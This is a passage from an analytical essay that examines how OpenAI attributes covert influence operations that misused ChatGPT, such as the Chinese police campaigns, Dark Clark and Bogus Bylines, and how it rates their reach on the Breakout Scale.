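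OpenAI concluded that the activity "likely originated in the United States" but did not give its reasons. It can use its records to determine whether its own models wrote a particular text, but not to rule out another company's model, and it still has to infer the user's location. The case also shows how easily someone can plant a false clue about nationality, since a single Russian sentence convinced a large audience.

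### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's most ambitious attribution from its own data is in the February 2026 report. It linked one account to Chinese law enforcement and inferred from that account an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user's status reports contained many details that investigators could look for online, and some of the matches are much stronger evidence than others.

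The best match is the hashtag from the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, and the model refused. A later status report quoted the hashtag and followed most of that plan. Hardly anyone had seen the posts with the hashtag, and the related YouTube videos had at most four views each. Someone uninvolved in the campaign would have been unlikely to find this material, and even less likely to have described the campaign two weeks earlier.

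Other matches concern events that were already public. The user described a campaign to spread false news of the dissident Jie Lijian's death, but Voice of America had reported on those rumours in 2023. The user also gave the Chinese name of revealscum[.]com, the site that insulted dissidents, but OpenAI had published that domain in May 2024. Anyone who followed Chinese dissidents closely could have known about both.

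The estimate of the programme's size depends mostly on the user's own claims. One draft claimed 300 operators in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Officials have an obvious reason to inflate such numbers when reporting to their superiors, and OpenAI found only a handful of posts with the campaign's hashtags. The user explained this by saying that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which the platforms could confirm or deny.

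In one of the less flattering status reports, the user recorded that a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had drawn over 300 shares or comments. A user trying to impress a boss would have little reason to invent that figure. In 2023, American prosecutors had also accused Chinese police officers of similar harassment. A large police programme is therefore plausible, but OpenAI acknowledged that it could not "prove or disprove all the user's claims", and the staffing figures are among those it could not check.

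In August 2026 OpenAI described a Russian operation built around the website of the Burke Institute, which carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. Reporters can compare the copied work with the originals and read the index, but they couldn't learn from either where the operators were.

### When the operation concerns OpenAI's own business

In June 2026, OpenAI accused Chinese operators of campaigning against data centres, which OpenAI itself needs. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts. Users in the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", generated comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, which accounts posing as Americans then posted on X. OpenAI wrote that the users were likely part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology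 company with provincial governments as clients. They had asked ChatGPT to edit work reports about building credible fake accounts and avoiding detection by Facebook.

OpenAI did not name the company or explain why it withheld the name, although it had named STOIC, DigitSol and Comm&Sense in earlier reports. With a name, researchers could have searched for the company's contracts, because Chinese local governments publish many of their procurement notices.

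The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced cartoons of President Trump and criticism of American trade policy. Some prompts, such as requests for risk assessments of protests and of crowd movements in Shanghai, used terms that OpenAI associated with China's public security system. OpenAI could not establish which institution the users belonged to. It concluded only that they were likely supporting activities "aligned with the interests of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. That description also fits many people who do not work for the party.

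OpenAI also connected this group to X accounts that claimed, falsely according to OpenAI, that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the connection rests on public behaviour rather than OpenAI's own records. The accounts reposted material from Tech and Tariffs, and accounts from both groups once quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. This is fair evidence of a shared network of fake accounts but, as with STOIC, weaker evidence of a shared client.

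Several journalists pointed out that OpenAI had a stake in the subject. Derek B. Johnson of CyberScoop wrote that the company "is not a neutral party", though he added that it had not blamed foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to data centres. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing "convenient for OpenAI", and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* described a "convenient narrative" for technology developers. The subject was already political, and five days earlier Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) had covered similar accusations from the industry.

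Ben Nimmo told reporters on the day of publication that this was "not a case of an influence operation creating a debate". He called the views on both sides reasonable and sincerely held, and saw no sign that the operation had succeeded. His remarks answer the charge that OpenAI was dismissing its opponents as Chinese puppets, but they do not address the conflict of interest, since a company can describe a small campaign accurately and still benefit from publicising it.

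The objection gives little reason to think that OpenAI invented or exaggerated the evidence, because a company trying to discredit its critics would be unlikely to stress that the campaign had failed or that the operators had used its own product. Selective reporting is a more realistic worry. OpenAI gave a separate report to two campaigns that reached almost nobody, and filed it under "Global Affairs" on its website. Readers cannot know which other cases it investigated at the time and left out.

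Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) quotes Darren Linvill, an independent researcher who co-leads a group at Clemson University that tracks foreign influence campaigns. Of a coordinated Chinese effort against data centres, he said, "We haven't found much." Linvill did not test OpenAI's attribution, and his remark is compatible with its findings, because researchers looking for a large campaign could easily miss a small one.

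Others quickly described operations of probable Chinese origin as directed by the Chinese state. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from the same day, begins with "individuals in China" and then accuses the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting American openness. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) describes the operators as "working on behalf of Beijing", but OpenAI had identified clients only for Data Center Bandwagon, and those clients were provincial. OpenAI made the misreading easier by putting "PRC-linked" in the title of its report when it could not say whom the Tech and Tariffs users worked for.

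## How the reports rate impact with the Breakout Scale

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to rate an operation's reach, since even a firm attribution does not show whether anybody paid attention to it. Ben Nimmo designed the scale in 2020, before he joined the company, and set it out in *The Breakout Scale*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Most ratings depend on whether the content left the platform where it started and whether it left the community that first saw it.

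| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It stays in one community but appears on several platforms, or it reaches several communities on one platform |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it outside social media |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
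| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

If no real users notice an operation, its only "community" is in effect its own fake accounts, so OpenAI tends to write about breakout to "authentic audiences", meaning real people.

A rating describes how far content spread. It does not identify the actor, since a student and an intelligence service could both reach Category Three, and it does not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The numbers are ranks, so Category Four does not mean twice the effect of Category Two. The clause about violence is an exception because it depends on what a post contains. Taken literally, it would put an unread call for violence in the highest category.

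### Followers, views and real audiences

OpenAI rated all five operations in its May 2024 report One or Two. Bad Grammar, the Russian network that wrote replies on Telegram, got a One because it used a single platform and showed no sign of spreading beyond it. Doppelganger got a Two because its operators had posted on X, Facebook and 9GAG as well as on their own websites, though OpenAI saw no breakout to real audiences there either. An operator can therefore move from One to Two by opening accounts on another platform, without attracting more public interest.

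Nimmo said the ratings were low because AI had not solved the operators' main problem. He told reporters that it helped them produce more content and translate it, but they still needed a credible way to put that content in front of people, according to KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel*.

Large follower counts do not necessarily raise a rating. The network that supported Bawumia in Ghana, which OpenAI linked to the company DigitSol, included an account with about 900,000 followers, yet OpenAI rated the network Two. That is reasonable, because operators can buy followers, and even real followers may ignore what an account posts.

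It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's rating of the Burke Institute operation in August 2026. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed that operation at the lower end of Category Three, citing "some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". Most of the operation's posts had few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The only sizeable audience OpenAI reported was on the operation's Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI may have had reason to think these followers were real and the Ghanaian ones were not, but follower counts alone would not justify the higher rating.

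View counts are also an unreliable guide to whether an operation has broken out. By August 2025, a TikTok video from the Russian operation "Stop News" had 63,300 views, and the operation's 50 YouTube videos averaged about 5,100. OpenAI (2025) found no evidence that anyone had shared the YouTube videos elsewhere or that the media had cited them. It also explained that it had rated the operation Category Three in October 2024 largely because of apparent "information partnerships".

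OpenAI said that Sneer Review, the Chinese-origin network whose users drafted a performance review, would rate a Three only if the engagement with its posts was genuine. Fake accounts can like and share one another's posts, and social media platforms are much better placed to detect this than OpenAI, which knows who wrote a comment with ChatGPT but has no special way to tell who read it.

### Whether a paid article counts as breakout

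OpenAI gave a Category Four rating to Sponsored Discontent, the operation that placed Spanish-language articles in Latin American news outlets. It based the rating on the sites' readership and could not measure engagement with the articles, which few of those readers may have opened.

At least one article carried a "sponsored" label, and Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports that sites ran some of the articles as sponsored content. Nimmo's definition of Category Four requires mainstream media to amplify the operation, which ordinarily suggests that an editor came across the material and thought it worth repeating. Selling space is a different decision, and if it also counts as amplification, anyone with an advertising budget can reach Category Four by paying for placement.

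Paid articles arguably count because the scale measures where content ends up, however it got there. A reader in Lima who sees an unlabelled article in a familiar newspaper has no reason to treat it as an advertisement. This is a good argument for counting unlabelled articles but a poor one for counting labelled ones, because the label tells readers that somebody paid. OpenAI's rating of Four is defensible as a statement that the content reached news sites, but it is weak evidence that Latin American journalists found the content persuasive. A separate note on payment would have prevented readers from confusing the two.

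An Iranian operation that OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines" raises the same question, though it involved no payment. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 published articles and rated this part of the operation Four. It rated the operators' social media comments, which drew little response, only Two. The separate ratings were sensible because a single number would have hidden this difference.

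Some of the outlets had large audiences, and one had nearly two million Facebook followers. But the outlets also included the community section of the American site Daily Kos, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), which cites NPR. Staff do not review posts there before publication, so an article in that section is more like a social media post than a newspaper article, even though it appears on a news site.

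OpenAI concludes from the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed that those that place content in real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, but if OpenAI measures reach by these ratings, it is also partly true by definition. The scale puts any operation that mainstream media amplify in at least Category Four, while one confined to social media cannot normally rise above Category Three without help from somebody prominent.

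### Dark Clark

OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating to "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America that it disclosed on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. OpenAI named it after "Mia Clark", an invented person through whom the operators appear to have controlled a research organisation called the Social Research Center.

The centre presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators used the Clark persona to hire, pay and direct local researchers. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles by the centre, many of them original research. It concluded that the staff did not know they were working for Russians, and called the centre "the most complex attempt to run a front identity" it had disrupted, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*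 (2026) reports.

Most of the operation's other activity seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some targeted domestic politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators used ChatGPT to forge documents that looked like leaks and to script audio recordings. Some of this material appeared online, and a few of the false claims became prominent enough for fact-checkers to examine and officials to deny.

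The published evidence of Russian origin resembles that in earlier cases. Antoniuk reports that the operators wrote mainly in Russian, appeared to be in Russia and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on access from there. The attribution again depends partly on whatever OpenAI used to locate the accounts. The operation's hostility to Ukraine also makes a Russian origin more likely.

OpenAI did not name a specific threat actor, but it reported possible connections to Politology, also known as La Compania. Reporters have described Politology as a successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who founded the Wagner mercenary group. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes the evidence for these connections. The operators repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology and Wagner. They also claimed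 credit for work that others had already linked to Politology, including anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and a false story that Argentina's President Javier Milei had bought Cartier collars for his dogs.

The claims of credit are weak evidence, because OpenAI also found that the operators took credit for events they had no part in. A rival contractor might well have taken credit for Politology's successes. OpenAI was right to leave open whether the same organisation was behind both.

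Lautman also recounts an investigation by Forbidden Stories, a journalists' network, which used leaked documents to report that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, had taken over Politology. Attributing Dark Clark to the SVR depends on both that report and the uncertain link between Dark Clark and Politology. A separate investigation found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT subscriptions, but did not connect the subscriptions to the Dark Clark accounts. Only OpenAI could compare the invoices with its customer records.

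### How far the Category Five rating depends on the operators' word

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create the campaign material itself. Much of what OpenAI knows about the operation's successes therefore comes from these reports, which the operators wrote to impress their superior. OpenAI warned that the operators' claims "cannot be taken at face value".

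An episode in Peru shows how much of the rating still holds in light of that warning. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools from a fake address, posing as Lima's regional education directorate, and told them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. They said that some schools complied and sent back photographs, and that they then placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish press.

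OpenAI found matching stories in both countries, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. That reaction is the part of the episode that best fits Category Five, and anyone who can find the articles can check it. It is a fairly modest example, though, because a politician quoted in an article has done less to spread a story than one who repeats it to supporters unprompted.

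The stories and the reaction show that the content spread, but not who started it. To establish that, OpenAI needed to connect the operators to the emails or the articles. Drafts in the operators' ChatGPT accounts would be good evidence. A report by the operators would be much more convincing if they wrote it before the articles appeared, because afterwards they could have read about the events in the newspapers and claimed credit for them, as they did with other events.

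If the schools did hold the events, the operation arguably belongs in Category Six, because a fake email led to concrete action. But the claim that the schools complied came from the operators' own reports. OpenAI's Category Five rating depends less on those reports than a Six would have, although it still depends on the operators having been responsible for the stories.

### Small audiences and changed minds

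A low rating can be misleading when an operation's operators never wanted a large audience. Chinese police who spread a false report of a dissident's death may care only whether the dissident and a few friends see it. If those people stop speaking in public, the operation has succeeded, even if it is still rated a One. The Burke Institute's operators apparently also wanted to reach a specialist audience. Brandt reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that Meta found the operators had tried to place invented research papers on academic hosting sites.

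OpenAI partly addresses this by explaining an operation's impact in words as well as rating it. It said the Burke Institute operation was significant less for its audience than for the infrastructure it had built. Still, the rating is easier to repeat than the explanation, and journalists who report only "Category One" may give the impression that nobody was harmed.

A more basic objection is that how far an operation spreads is a poor measure of its effect. A story that reaches a hundred undecided officials may have more effect than one that is widely shared. To learn whether Dark Clark made Argentines think worse of Ukraine, a researcher would have to compare people who saw its material with similar people who did not, ideally using surveys from before and after. This is difficult because people who follow pro-Russian channels probably disliked Ukraine already.

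Nimmo argues in his paper that investigators rarely have reliable information about an operation's goals, and that even the people who run such operations find their impact hard to measure. He therefore wanted a scale based on data that are "observable, replicable, verifiable", and available as soon as the content appears. Investigators have to decide quickly which operations deserve attention, so a survey that takes a year is of little use to them.

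This justifies using the scale to set priorities but not treating its ratings as measurements of impact, although the paper's subtitle presents the scale as one and OpenAI puts its ratings under the heading "Impact". The paper's summary is more careful and describes the scale as a way to compare "probable impact".

### Who does the rating

Nimmo, who designed the scale, was the principal investigator on the OpenAI team that applies it. This isn't improper, and he presumably understands the categories better than anyone, but it means that he and his colleagues also decide doubtful cases, such as whether a paid article counts. OpenAI has an interest in both low ratings, which suggest that its products have done little harm, and high ones, which make its investigators' work look more important.

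Independent ratings would help, and for some operations they would be fairly easy to make. Another researcher could use OpenAI's list of Sponsored Discontent articles to decide whether they justify a Four. Bogus Bylines is harder to check because, according to Antoniuk, OpenAI did not identify the publications. Brandt, who formerly directed the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, was well qualified to rate the Burke Institute operation independently but repeated OpenAI's rating.

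Even an independent rater would usually start from the posts OpenAI had found. If an operation has other posts that nobody has connected to it, both OpenAI's rating and the independent one may be too low. In the Peer Review case, OpenAI found none of the group's comments online.
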